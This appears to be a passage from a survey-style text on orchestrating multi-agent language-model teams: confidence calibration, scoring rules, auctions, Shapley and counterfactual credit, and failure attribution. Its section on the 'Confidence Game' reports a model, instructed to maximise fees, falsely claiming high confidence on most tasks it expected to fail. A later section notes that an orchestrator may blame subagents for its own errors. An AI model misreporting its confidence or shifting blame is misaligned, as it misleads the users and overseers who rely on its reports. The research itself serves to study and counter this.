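The estimate barely changes when the coder says it is confident, but falls by 30 points when it expresses doubt. An orchestrator with a coder like this should mostly ignore its confidence and pay attention to its doubt.

All these corrections assume that the subagent keeps reporting in the same way. A subagent that is honestly overconfident probably will, but one that exaggerates to get the job can respond to the correction by exaggerating more. If the orchestrator learns to read "90%" as 75%, the subagent can say "99%" instead. Once it says "99%" before every task, the orchestrator can do no better than read "99%" as the subagent's average success rate, which is already in the record.

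### When exaggeration pays

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that knows its chances of success and may lie about them. The main version has two rounds. In each round, the user has a task worth 1 and can do it personally, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50. The user can also delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.10, which the agent keeps even if it fails. The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones, and only the agent knows which kind it has. It reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate. Delegating is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%.

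The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often it gets easy tasks. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one tries to maximize its fees. The user sees the result only after delegating, and then updates its beliefs about both the agent's type and how often it gets easy tasks.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the user expects every report to be true, they take a high report to mean that the task is easy, and they attribute any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task will therefore report high, because it can collect the fee without losing trust when it fails.

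In equilibrium the user is more suspicious, and the agent weighs today's fee against tomorrow's. If its reputation can survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the next fee, a bluff loses that fee 85% of the time, so the agent bluffs on every hard task only if it values today's fee at more than 0.85 times tomorrow's. Otherwise it bluffs on some of them.

The agent may also under-report, giving a low report on an easy task. This can benefit the agent if the user has learned to treat a low report as a sign that the task is easy. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks go to honest agents and 80 to strategic ones, and half of each group's tasks are easy. The honest agents report high on their 10 easy tasks and low on their 10 hard ones. The strategic agents report low on all 40 of their easy tasks and high on 32 of their 40 hard ones. In total, 40 of the 58 low reports (69%)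 are for easy tasks, compared with 10 of the 42 high reports (24%), so the user should delegate after a low report. This reversal can happen only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest, because honest agents report high on every easy task.

### How a model played the game

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent in 100 versions of the first round, with different levels of trust and weights on the next round. They told it the true chance of success each time, so a false report couldn't be an honest mistake. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never under-reported, claiming high confidence on 98% of easy tasks.

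The prompt also told the model that it was a strategic agent, that a strategic agent's report need not be true, and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore measures how a model behaves when instructed to pursue fees, and doesn't show that it would lie without such instructions. The rate also varied with the wording, from 62% to 86% across four other prompts. Where the theory predicted bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of them, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

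Arghal and colleagues then gave the model real maths questions without telling it its chances of success. Asked directly, it stated an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, so the gap grew from about 10 points to 19. Nearly two thirds of that increase came from the fall in accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. The model's stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the average difference between them fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

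Arghal and colleagues used the 56% bluffing rate and the rules of the game to calculate how much a user loses by believing false reports. The loss was 68% of what the user would gain by delegating to honest agents. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the agent bluffs.

Knowing this may not help, as a single round shows. Suppose the agent is strategic, half its tasks are easy, and it bluffs on 56% of the hard ones. Without the agent, the user gets 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 per task. An honest agent would raise this to 0.625, because delegating an easy task is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. With the bluffing agent, the user also delegates 28% of all tasks by mistake and loses 0.45 on each, which cancels the gain of 0.125. A user who knows the bluffing rate can work out that the agent succeeds on 59.9% of the tasks it gives a high report, just under the 60% needed to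 delegate. The user's best response is to stop delegating, which prevents exploitation but still yields only 0.50, because the user can't tell which high reports are true.

The 68% figure is a calculation, and its assumptions could make it too high or too low. It assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, which Arghal and colleagues didn't test. It also assumes that agents that rarely get easy tasks behave like an agent that usually does, though a smaller experiment found that they bluff less. With the other prompts, the loss was as high as 85%.

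### Paying for accurate forecasts

In the Confidence Game, the agent faces no direct penalty for a false report. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, changes this by rewarding accuracy so that an agent scores best, on average, when it states its true belief.

Suppose an operator deducts the squared error from a subagent's pay, and the subagent has a 40% chance of success. If it reports 0.4, the deduction is 0.6² = 0.36 when it succeeds and 0.4² = 0.16 when it fails. On average it loses

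0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

If it reports 0.7, the deductions are 0.09 and 0.49, and the average is

0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33.

If a subagent overstates or understates its chance of success by 0.3, its expected payment falls by 0.09, the square of the error, so it does best by telling the truth. This works only if the subagent or its owner cares about the payment, or if an operator uses the score as a reward in training.

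The incentive to report honestly can fail if the operator also uses the report to decide who gets the job. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses this conflict with an example in which the operator wants to approve any agent with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent on the same scale as the score. If the operator approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent with a 20% chance will report 0.4, because the exaggeration lowers its expected score by only 0.2² = 0.04. Agents with chances as low as 10% can win approval this way without a net loss.

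Lovén and Tarkoma solve this by raising the approval threshold to 0.7. For an agent with a 40% chance, exaggerating by 0.3 is just worth the penalty. An agent with a 35% chance would have to exaggerate by 0.35, for a penalty of 0.12, so it reports the truth and doesn't get the job. The operator now approves exactly the agents it wants. But every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% still falsely reports 0.7, so the reports shouldn't be used for anything else.

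To set the bar, the operator has to know how much the job is worth to the agent. If it is worth 0.25, agents will exaggerate their chances by up to 0.5, so one with a 20% chance will clear the bar of 0.7. If the job is worth more than 0.36, no bar can separate agents with a 40% chance from those slightly below, because both can gain by claiming certainty. The penalty for that claim is only 0.6² = 0.36 at a 40% chance, and it is barely higher just below 40%.

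An orchestrator also can't score a subagent's forecast about a task the subagent never attempted. It could sometimes assign the job to a random subagent and give those results more weight, as it did when correcting its records for past assignments. That would supply the missing results, but a subagent would still gain from winning the job.

### What a second-price auction guarantees

In a second-price auction for work, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, so an agent's best bid is its true cost, whatever its rivals bid. Suppose a task costs an agent 3 and its only rival bids 5. The agent receives 5 whether it bids 1, 3 or 4.90, so it can't raise its pay by bidding above its cost. Bidding below its cost is risky, because if the rival had bid 2.50, the agent could win the task, receive 2.50 and lose 0.50.

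This guarantee covers costs, but if the orchestrator also considers each agent's stated chance of success without tying payment to the result, every agent does best by claiming 100%. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making payment depend on the result. The orchestrator scores each agent by its expected value, calculated from the chance and cost it states, and picks the agent with the highest score. The winner receives the full value of the task if its work passes a check and nothing if it fails. In both cases the orchestrator then subtracts the runner-up's score.

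With the earlier figures, H's score is 6 and L's is 5. H wins, receives 10 − 5 = 5 if it passes, and pays 5 if it fails. After its cost of 3, it makes an average profit of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 − 3 = 1. Now suppose L claims 100%, which raises its score to 9. It wins, receives 10 − 6 = 4 if it passes and pays 6 if it fails. Its average result is

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 − 1 = −1.

L would have been better off telling the truth and losing the auction.

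The rule gives agents a reason to report their true estimates, but it can't make those estimates accurate. If L's true estimate is that it will always succeed, it still wins, and the orchestrator gets the worse agent. The rule also rewards work that passes the check, which may not be correct. Suppose L's work passes 90% of the time but is right only 60% of the time. L can then truthfully report a 90% chance of passing, win with a score of 8, and make an average profit of 0.9 × 10 − 6 − 1 = 2. The orchestrator keeps 3 on average, compared with 5 when H does the job. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss from such errors has an upper limit, which grows with the size of the errors.

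In a test on recorded answers from 11 models, the auction balanced quality and cost better than five other methods on all six benchmarks, by margins of 0.0003 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small trained predictors produced the bids, so no model stated its own chances or had a reason to lie. The results are therefore evidence about the forecasts but not about honesty.

The proof of truthfulness also assumes that an agent learns nothing about its own chances from a rival's bid. That is doubtful for copies of one model, because a low forecast from one copy suggests that the task will be hard for the others. Risk can also distort reports, because H has to pay 5 when it fails, and an owner who can't afford that may understate H's chances or keep it out of the auction. *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (2015) proves that, in a related class of auctions, paying agents after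 their work is checked produces truthful reports only if they care about their average result and not about the risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that each seller keep a deposit to cover its losses.

The auction also needs competition between bidders. If the same company owns H and L, it can enter H alone. The runner-up's score is then zero, so H receives 10 when it passes and pays nothing when it fails. The company's average profit rises from 1 to 6, and the orchestrator keeps nothing. The orchestrator can limit this loss by entering its own best alternative as a bid. If it could do the task itself for a net value of 4, it subtracts 4 from H's payment and keeps at least 4 on average, provided the check is accurate.

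## Measuring each subagent's contribution to a shared result

An auction can pay a subagent according to whether its own work passes a check. In the phone-number job, however, a planner, a coder and a checker produced one fix together, and a passing test doesn't show how much each of them contributed. To measure each one's credit, the orchestrator compares the outcome with a counterfactual, in which one subagent or message is different:

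credit = expected outcome − expected outcome with one thing changed.

Both terms are averages, because the same agents can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The measured contribution also depends on what is replaced, what replaces it, which later steps run again and how the operator scores the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) points out that each combination of these choices defines a different quantity.

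A subagent can appear to help or hurt the team depending on which outcome is scored. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) swapped the models behind the members of a medical team, one at a time. Swapping the safety reviewer's model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1 point and the team's ethics score by 8, so the original model had helped with both. Swapping the specialist's model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 points, so the original model had helped accuracy slightly but hurt the ethics score.

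### Equal shares, removal and the Shapley value

Suppose an operator has tried every possible team on many bugs like the phone-number one:

| Team | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Coder alone | 0.5 |
| Planner and coder | 0.7 |
| Coder and checker | 0.6 |
| Planner, coder and checker | 0.9 |
| Any team without the coder | 0 |

The simplest measure is equal shares, which gives each agent 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. It needs no counterfactual, but it doesn't show who did what. In an example from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), two members of a team reported the same correct finding and a third made only wrong claims, but a shared team reward gave all three the same amount.

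The difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had without the agent:

Planner: 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

Coder: 0.9 − 0 = 0.9

Checker: 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early source, calls this measure of an agent's contribution the "wonderful life utility" because it resembles the change in the shared result if the agent "had never existed". The operator can also replace the agent's action with a default one, such as a standard one-line plan.

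These credits add up to 1.4, though the team succeeds only 90% of the time, because removal counts some gains more than once. The coder achieves 0.5 alone. Adding the planner to the coder adds 0.2, adding the checker to the coder adds 0.1, and using all three together adds a further 0.1. Each pair's gain disappears if either member leaves, so removal credits it in full to both. The last 0.1 depends on all three agents, so it is counted three times.

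The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It assembles the team one agent at a time, records how much each agent adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order. Three agents can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Planner adds | Coder adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, checker | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Planner, checker, coder | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, checker | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
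| Coder, checker, planner | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Checker, planner, coder | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Checker, coder, planner | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.133** | **0.683** | **0.083** |

The averages add up to 0.9. In effect, the Shapley value splits each joint gain equally among the agents needed to produce it. The planner gets 0.133, which is half of the 0.2 that it and the coder gain together plus a third of the 0.1 that needs all three agents.

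For a larger team of n agents, the general formula is

Shapley value = sum over every team S without the agent of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × (result of S with the agent − result of S),

where s is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before the agent. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a way to apply it to language models. The harness replays the original trace up to the missing agent's first turn. After that, the remaining agents write new messages, and the missing agent contributes nothing or a standard reply. Their paper is a proposal without experiments.

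Removal credit is a better guide than Shapley value to whether an agent is worth keeping. Suppose running the planner uses resources worth 0.2 of a solved task. Dropping it would lose 0.3, so the orchestrator should keep it, but an orchestrator that went by its Shapley value of 0.133 would drop it. Before dropping two agents, the orchestrator has to test removing both together, because the loss can differ from the sum of their removal credits. Without the planner and the checker, success would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 0.4, while their removal credits add up to 0.5.

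The coder's large credit also doesn't mean that this coder is unusually good. If the same team would succeed 80% of the time with another coder, choosing this one gains only 0.1. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in teams with an orchestrator on a planning task set in Minecraft. Measuring credit by removing an agent concentrated it on agents whose absence broke the system, while measuring it by swapping in a different model spread it more evenly.

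### Four axioms and their limits

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only measure that satisfies four axioms. These axioms are reasonable rules for dividing a fixed payment, but an orchestrator may need to assign credit for a different purpose.

Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the team's result. This matters if the credits are shares of a fee, but not when the orchestrator is deciding which subagents to keep. The requirement is also why the planner's credit above was less than its cost.

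Symmetry requires equal credit for two agents that add the same amount to every team, even if one charges ten times as much, unless the operator subtracts costs from the result. Symmetry also makes credit depend on how the operator divides the work among agents. Suppose a planner and a coder are both needed for every success, so each gets half the credit. If the operator splits the coder into an editor and a test writer, both still needed, each of the three agents gets a third. The same coding work now gets two thirds of the credit instead of half.

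Under the null-player axiom, an agent that adds nothing to any team gets no credit. This is reasonable in principle, but the orchestrator can measure what an agent adds only on the tasks it has tried. A checker would look like a null player if the coder happened to make no mistakes on those tasks.

Additivity means that if the operator adds the scores of two results, each agent's credit for the total is the sum of its credits for the two. This works for two separate bugs but is less useful when one result is worthless without the other. A fix that deletes a user's phone number as required but also erases other users' addresses isn't worth half as much as a fix that deletes the number and leaves the addresses intact, so the operator has to score the two requirements together.

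Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, also regard additivity as the hardest axiom to defend, but they prove that weakening it leaves another problem. Any rule that combines the weaker version with efficiency has to ignore the options an agent passed up. If the rule also satisfies the null-player axiom, it can give an agent the most credit for a worse choice. Suppose a coder can write its own fix, worth 0.6, or install a teammate's finished fix, worth 1. It gets the whole 0.6 for its own fix, but a Shapley value of only 0.5 for installing the teammate's, because that result needs both of them. This matters if credit affects what the coder chooses.

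The Shapley value also averages over orders that could never occur, such as a checker starting before there is any code. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a workflow fixes part of the order. But using only the real order doesn't solve the problem. With the order planner, coder, checker, the credits are 0, 0.7 and 0.2. The planner gets nothing because a plan is useless until another agent carries it out.

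### Replacing one message

Removal and the Shapley value measure how much an agent's presence contributes to the result. To judge whether a particular message was good, an orchestrator can instead replace it with others the same agent might have written and rerun the rest of the job.

The two comparisons can give opposite results for the same message. Suppose the team fixes a certain bug 90% of the time with a typical plan and 60% of the time without one, and the planner writes a poor plan that gives an 80% chance. Its credit is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 compared with no plan, but 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 compared with the planner's usual work. The +0.2 is a reason to keep using the planner, while the −0.1 is a reason to want a different plan. The two credits differ by 0.3 for every plan the planner could write on this bug, and more runs don't reduce that difference.

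*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the second comparison, called C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation). C3 estimates a message's advantage over the average of the messages the agent might write at that point in the job, so it has to sample some of them.

C3 works in four steps:

1. The harness restores the run to the moment before the message.
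2. The same agent writes several alternative messages from the same context.
3. The later agents finish the job several times after each alternative, and a verifier scores the results.
4. The method takes each alternative's average score and subtracts the average score of the other alternatives.

Suppose the planner writes four plans and the rest of the team finishes the job four times with each. The plans lead to 4, 3, 3 and 2 successes, or average scores of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The first plan's credit is

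1 − (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = +0.33.

The two middle plans get 0, and the last gets −0.33. Each plan is left out of its own comparison because a good plan would otherwise raise the average it is compared with. If the average included all four plans, the first would get only +0.25.

The estimate is unbiased if the trace contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues' workflows meet this condition by design, because each agent reads only the task, earlier messages and fixed instructions. In other systems, the harness has to record tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. It can also redraw a random element, as long as it uses the same distribution as before. This adds noise but not bias.

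*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a similar, older comparison, the "Aristocrat utility", which measures an agent's action against its average action. C3 runs the alternatives instead of calculating their effects from a formula.

The right counterfactual depends on what the operator plans to change. Lu and colleagues compared ways of choosing one agent whose instructions to improve. Choosing by Shapley values based on removal led to a success rate of 44.2%, compared with 48.0% when they tested improved instructions on one agent at a time and picked the agent that gained most.

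### How many re-runs credit needs

Four runs per plan is a small sample. With n alternatives and c runs of each, the variance of C3's estimate is

σ² × n / (c × (n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of a single run's result. At a success rate of 75%, σ² is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Four plans with four runs each then give a variance of 0.0625, or a standard error of 0.25. The best plan's +0.33 could easily be luck. Sixteen runs per plan would halve the standard error to 0.125.

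The formula doesn't include the number of agents, and Chen and colleagues found that it predicted the actual noise to within 10% in workflows of 2 to 10 steps. But long workflows are still harder to measure, because a fixed budget has to cover more messages and one early message may make little difference to the result.

Chen and colleagues tested this by splitting the runs of each alternative in half and checking whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for the first message in a two-agent chain, 0.16 with three agents and 0.01 with ten. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restated the problem, so there was little to rank. Going by their variance figures, matching the two-agent result would take roughly 100 runs per alternative in each half instead of 2. The correlations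 exclude questions on which either half scored every alternative the same, so they cover cases where the message seemed to matter.

Measuring a subagent's contribution by removing it has the same difficulty. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a four-agent system for diagnosing rare diseases in which only one agent could change the ranking of diagnoses. The share of the 1,122 patients whose top-ranked diagnosis was correct still differed by up to 2.4 percentage points between single runs with and without the other agents. A 2-point difference in one such comparison is therefore not evidence that the removed agent contributed.

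Credits picked out because they look large in noisy data also tend to shrink when measured again. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, removed messages one at a time and found 73 that had a wrong answer but seemed to help the model that read them. In new runs, 34 of the 73 passed a test of whether they helped, while Yang and colleagues expected at most 11 to 21 to pass by chance. The average effect was 35% of its original size.

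### Predicting credit instead of running it

Training a critic, a model that predicts the result from the message and its context, takes less compute. Chen and colleagues compared a critic with C3 on 79 points in two-agent maths runs that the critic hadn't trained on. They used 16 new runs per alternative as the reference. C3, with four runs per alternative, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, and the critic had 0.29. Two separate references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best possible score.

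The critic needed no re-runs at these points. It was a small model trained on 400 decision points, and a larger one might do better, but training this one on up to four times as much data didn't close the gap.

Credit is hard to predict because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If some bugs have a 10% chance of being fixed and others 90%, a critic that is off by 5 points on each predicts success very well, but it can't reliably identify a message that changes the chance by 2 points.

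*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested four critics in a simulation with eight firefighting agents. The critics predicted the team's results well, with an R² of about 0.9 (1 is perfect), but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by re-running the simulation. They also ranked the possible actions almost identically for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which can do quite different things. Even 256 re-runs per action were too few to establish the correct order, so Moghaddasi could judge only the size of the credit, not the rankings.

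Chen and colleagues also used C3 as the advantage in training. In their two-agent team, one agent wrote a plan and the other solved the problem, both using Qwen3-4B. The team solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark after training with C3, and 74.5% after training with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. The difference was 8.28 points over five training runs, but the differences on three other maths benchmarks were not statistically significant.

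The 8-point gain also came with a limit of 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048, the untrained model already solved 88.5% of MATH500, and training with C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Much of the gain may therefore reflect learning to fit a solution into a short answer. At the longer limit, C3 still used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a method with a critic, because C3 regenerates only the messages after the one it tests.

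### Hard cases

Suppose a team has two coders that solve exactly the same half of all bugs, so its success rate is 50% with either coder or both. If the orchestrator measures credit by how much the success rate falls when it removes one agent, each coder gets zero. If it then dropped every agent with zero credit, it would lose both coders and solve nothing. The Shapley value gives each coder 0.25, which shows that their work is useful but not that one of them is redundant. Removal does show the redundancy, but the orchestrator should drop only one coder and then measure again, because the remaining coder's credit will rise to 0.5.

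Lu and colleagues found this in a test of office tasks, where two agents had the same role and the second added nothing. Scoring agents by removal gave most of the team close to zero credit, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.50 with the Shapley ranking. Yang, Mallick and colleagues argue that the Shapley value discourages duplicated work by giving it almost no credit, but a duplicate can take half the credit, as in the example of the two coders.

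A checker that finds no error because there is none also gets zero credit when credit is measured by removal, since the fix would have worked without it. Its average credit of 0.2 could come from saving one job in five and making no difference to the other four. The orchestrator should judge it on that average and not drop it after one uneventful job. But a checker that approves everything without reading would also get zero on that job. To tell the two checkers apart, the operator can replace the coder's correct change with a faulty one and see whether the checker objects. This is quicker than waiting for real errors, which appear in only one job in five.

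Approving correct code can also be useful. If the approval saves a person 20 minutes of review, the operator can count that time in the outcome, which gives the checker credit for it. The checker that approves everything also gets this credit, unless the outcome counts the damage from errors it lets through.

Now suppose the checker correctly warns that the fix will erase people's addresses, and the coder ignores it. The job fails with or without the warning, so the removal test gives the checker no credit. That score is accurate for the warning's effect, but the checker's ability is better measured by whether the job would have succeeded if the coder had acted on the warning. If it would have, the advice was good and the problem was in how the team used it. If the coder acts on only 20% of such warnings, and acting on any of them would save the job, a warning saves an average of 0.2 jobs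 in this team and 1 in a team that always listens. An orchestrator shouldn't drop the checker for its low credit in this case, because the coder is the agent that needs correcting.

A message can be useful when its answer is wrong. In one of Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues' examples, a model read five messages with wrong answers to an engineering problem, then tried to solve it. One message included a formula that gave the correct answer, 7.00 mm, but stated the answer as 1.73 mm. The model solved the problem in 13 of 40 runs with this message and in none of 20 without it. Removing a different message raised its success to 19 of 20 runs. A verifier that checked only the stated answers would have given all five messages the same score. The example is extreme, but it shows why credit for a message applies only to a particular reader and set of other messages.

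### Where re-running fails

If the planner's message led someone to send an email, restoring the trace doesn't unsend it. The recipient may already have replied, and a second email could get a different response. The same goes for payments, live websites and databases that other people are changing. A harness can use a copy of the database or a simulated inbox, but the measured credit then depends on how closely the copy matches the original. Stored tool results help only while the agents make the same requests as in the original run, and a new plan may lead the coder to search for something else.

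Coding work is easier to restore. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents partway through a task by repeating all their earlier commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment. The rebuilt state matched the original in 707 of 708 cases. But measuring the effect of a change still requires running the agents from that point. When Gonuguntla instead used each model's old logs to predict the effect of switching models, the prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real run showed a success.

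Hidden state can make it impossible to tell from the logs whether an agent's action helps or hurts on average. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, but a server can serve as a concrete one. Suppose an agent restarts the server whenever it detects a fault that the logs don't record. Faults occur in half of the jobs, and every job succeeds. If the restarts fix the faults and would be harmless at other times, restarting raises the success rate by an average of 50 percentage points across all jobs. If the faults are harmless and restarting a healthy server would crash it, restarting lowers the success rate by the same amount. The logs would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them could show which explanation is correct.

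Restoring the text may not restore the model exactly either. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, found in tests on single tokens that giving a model its earlier text again could change the credit estimate. Even when Matteson restored the model's full internal state, two passes disagreed on 9 to 23% of estimates based on one sample. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, also does not guarantee identical runs. In Gonuguntla's experiment, one model took a different action in more than 90% of restarts at that setting. An operator should therefore also repeat the unchanged run to learn how much its results vary.

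### The cost as teams grow

Equal shares require no extra runs. Removal requires testing the full team, then testing it again with each agent removed in turn. The exact Shapley value requires testing every possible team, and the number of possible teams doubles with each added agent. The table assumes 16 runs of each team and one message per agent. For replacement, it assumes four alternatives to each message and four runs of each alternative.

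| Agents | Removal | Exact Shapley value | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 112 | 48 |
| 5 | 96 | 496 | 80 |
| 10 | 176 | 16,368 | 160 |
| 20 | 336 | 16,777,200 | 320 |

Replacement takes less compute than its column suggests, because each run starts from the message being tested. Knowing the team can also reduce the number of runs. In the example, an operator who knows that every team without the coder fails can calculate the Shapley values by testing four teams instead of seven.

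For large teams, the operator can randomly sample the orders in which agents join instead of using every order. With 20 agents, 100 orders require at most 2,000 team tests instead of more than a million. The sampling error depends on how much an agent's contribution varies between orders. For the planner in the example, the standard error after 100 orders would be 0.014, plus any noise in the measured success rates. The operator can also group agents that do related work and first measure each group as if it were one agent.

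Comparing teams with and without a subagent on the same tasks reduces the noise in the estimate of its credit. To measure the planner's credit of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, the operator would need about 132 tasks with the planner and 132 different ones without it. If both teams do the same tasks, and the planner never turns a success into a failure, 84 tasks are enough. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) extends this idea by using the same random draws in the runs it compares, which works when tools give repeatable or stored results.

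Removing one agent at a time is often enough to measure contributions. In Lu and colleagues' tests on four benchmarks, removal used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that try many combinations of agents. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, depending on the type of change, and using either ranking to choose which agents to change led to similar results. An operator can therefore start with removal and try more combinations when several agents score close to zero, since the remaining agents may be making up for the one removed.

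Some methods avoid new runs. *AgentSoV* (2026) fits a linear model of how changes spread through a team and calculates each agent's contribution from it. This takes much less computation, but a linear model adds up separate effects, so it can miss gains that exist only when two agents work together, as with the planner and the coder.

Asking a language model to predict what would happen if a subagent were removed takes even less compute, but is much less reliable. Lu and colleagues compared these predictions with real removals on the Minecraft planning task. The model judges were wrong in about 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success for teams that failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and standard ways of improving a judge didn't consistently help.

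## Finding the subagent that caused a failure

A subagent that helps on average can still ruin a particular job. In the earlier example, adding the planner raised the team's success rate from 60% to 90%, but a wrong plan may have caused some of the remaining failures. The orchestrator can use the average to decide whether to keep the planner. But to repair a failed job or stop the fault from recurring, it has to find out what went wrong in that run, which researchers call failure attribution.

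### The decisive error

Most work on failure attribution looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Everything before that step stays as it was, and the run continues from the corrected version. Suppose a shop owner wants free shipping on orders over $50, and the log reads as follows:

1. The orchestrator passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner reports that the shop stores prices in dollars. In fact it stores them in cents.
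3. The coder makes shipping free when the stored total is above 50.
4. The checker tries a $60 order, which ships free, and approves the change.
5. The orchestrator tells the owner that the job is done.

Every order over 50 cents now ships free. With a correct plan at step 2, the coder would have written 5,000 instead of 50. The coder could also have prevented the failure at step 3 by looking up the unit, and the checker could have done so at step 4 by trying a $20 order. Correcting any one of these steps would have been enough, and the definition picks step 2 because it came first.

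Agents vary between runs, so a correction may prevent the failure in some re-runs but not in others. The operator has to decide how often it must work before accepting the suspected cause. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accepts a suspected cause if at least two of three re-runs succeed after the correction.

### Double errors, missed errors and bad instructions

Suppose the same job has no checker, and a second coder adds the rule to the mobile app but makes a mistake that crashes the app. Either this mistake or the planner's is enough to fail the job. If the app coder makes this mistake in 20% of runs, the job succeeds in 80% of re-runs with a corrected plan, and the planner gets all the blame. If the app coder makes it in 90% of runs, no single correction is likely to work, so the run has no decisive error even though two agents made serious ones. The operator should then look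 for the smallest set of corrections that works.

The definition also never blames a checker for missing a mistake, because the agent that made the mistake acted earlier. A checker that approved everything could go through hundreds of failed jobs without being assigned a single decisive error. The orchestrator therefore needs a separate measure for checkers, such as the share of faulty changes they caught, regardless of which agent made the mistakes.

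Now suppose the owner wanted the $50 to apply after discounts, but the orchestrator told the coder to use the total before discounts, and the coder did so correctly. The decisive error is the orchestrator's instruction, although the fault first appears in the coder's work. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a model to judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at the suspected step. This test clears the coder if it never saw the owner's request, but it requires a record of what the coder saw. As *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes, the benchmark TraceElephant supplies this context for every step. Many other logs contain only what each agent wrote.

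### The orchestrator as judge of its own mistakes

When the owner complains about the discounts, the orchestrator can see that the coder's rule is wrong. To assign blame correctly, it also has to check whether its own instruction was wrong. If it misread the owner's request the first time, it may do so again. It may also have an incentive to blame the coder, if the operator trains it on such verdicts or uses them to choose between orchestrators.

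Sometimes the orchestrator and the subagent are both at fault. In one log that Ma and colleagues examined, an orchestrator told a web-browsing subagent to click on a control that didn't exist. The subagent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Blaming only the subagent would leave the orchestrator free to give the subagent's replacement the same impossible instruction.

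A separate judge with the full trace avoids the conflict of interest. Two re-runs can also help determine whether the instruction or the coder caused the failure. In one, the same coder gets a corrected instruction, and in the other, a different coder gets the original instruction. If the first succeeds and the second fails in the same way as before, the instruction is the likely cause.

### How accurately models find the error

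Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Several people read each log independently, named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and settled disagreements by discussion. In the first tests, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Based on figures in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), always blaming the first step would score about 12% for the exact step.

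Some of the difficulty came from the test itself. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built part of the benchmark from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and repeating the annotators' guidance in the prompt. They also reviewed the labels of 29 logs and considered 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In 9, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In 5, the agents shared the fault, and in 7, the labelled step contained no clear error. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the other 15 logs but only 7% of the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows several failure-causing steps per log.

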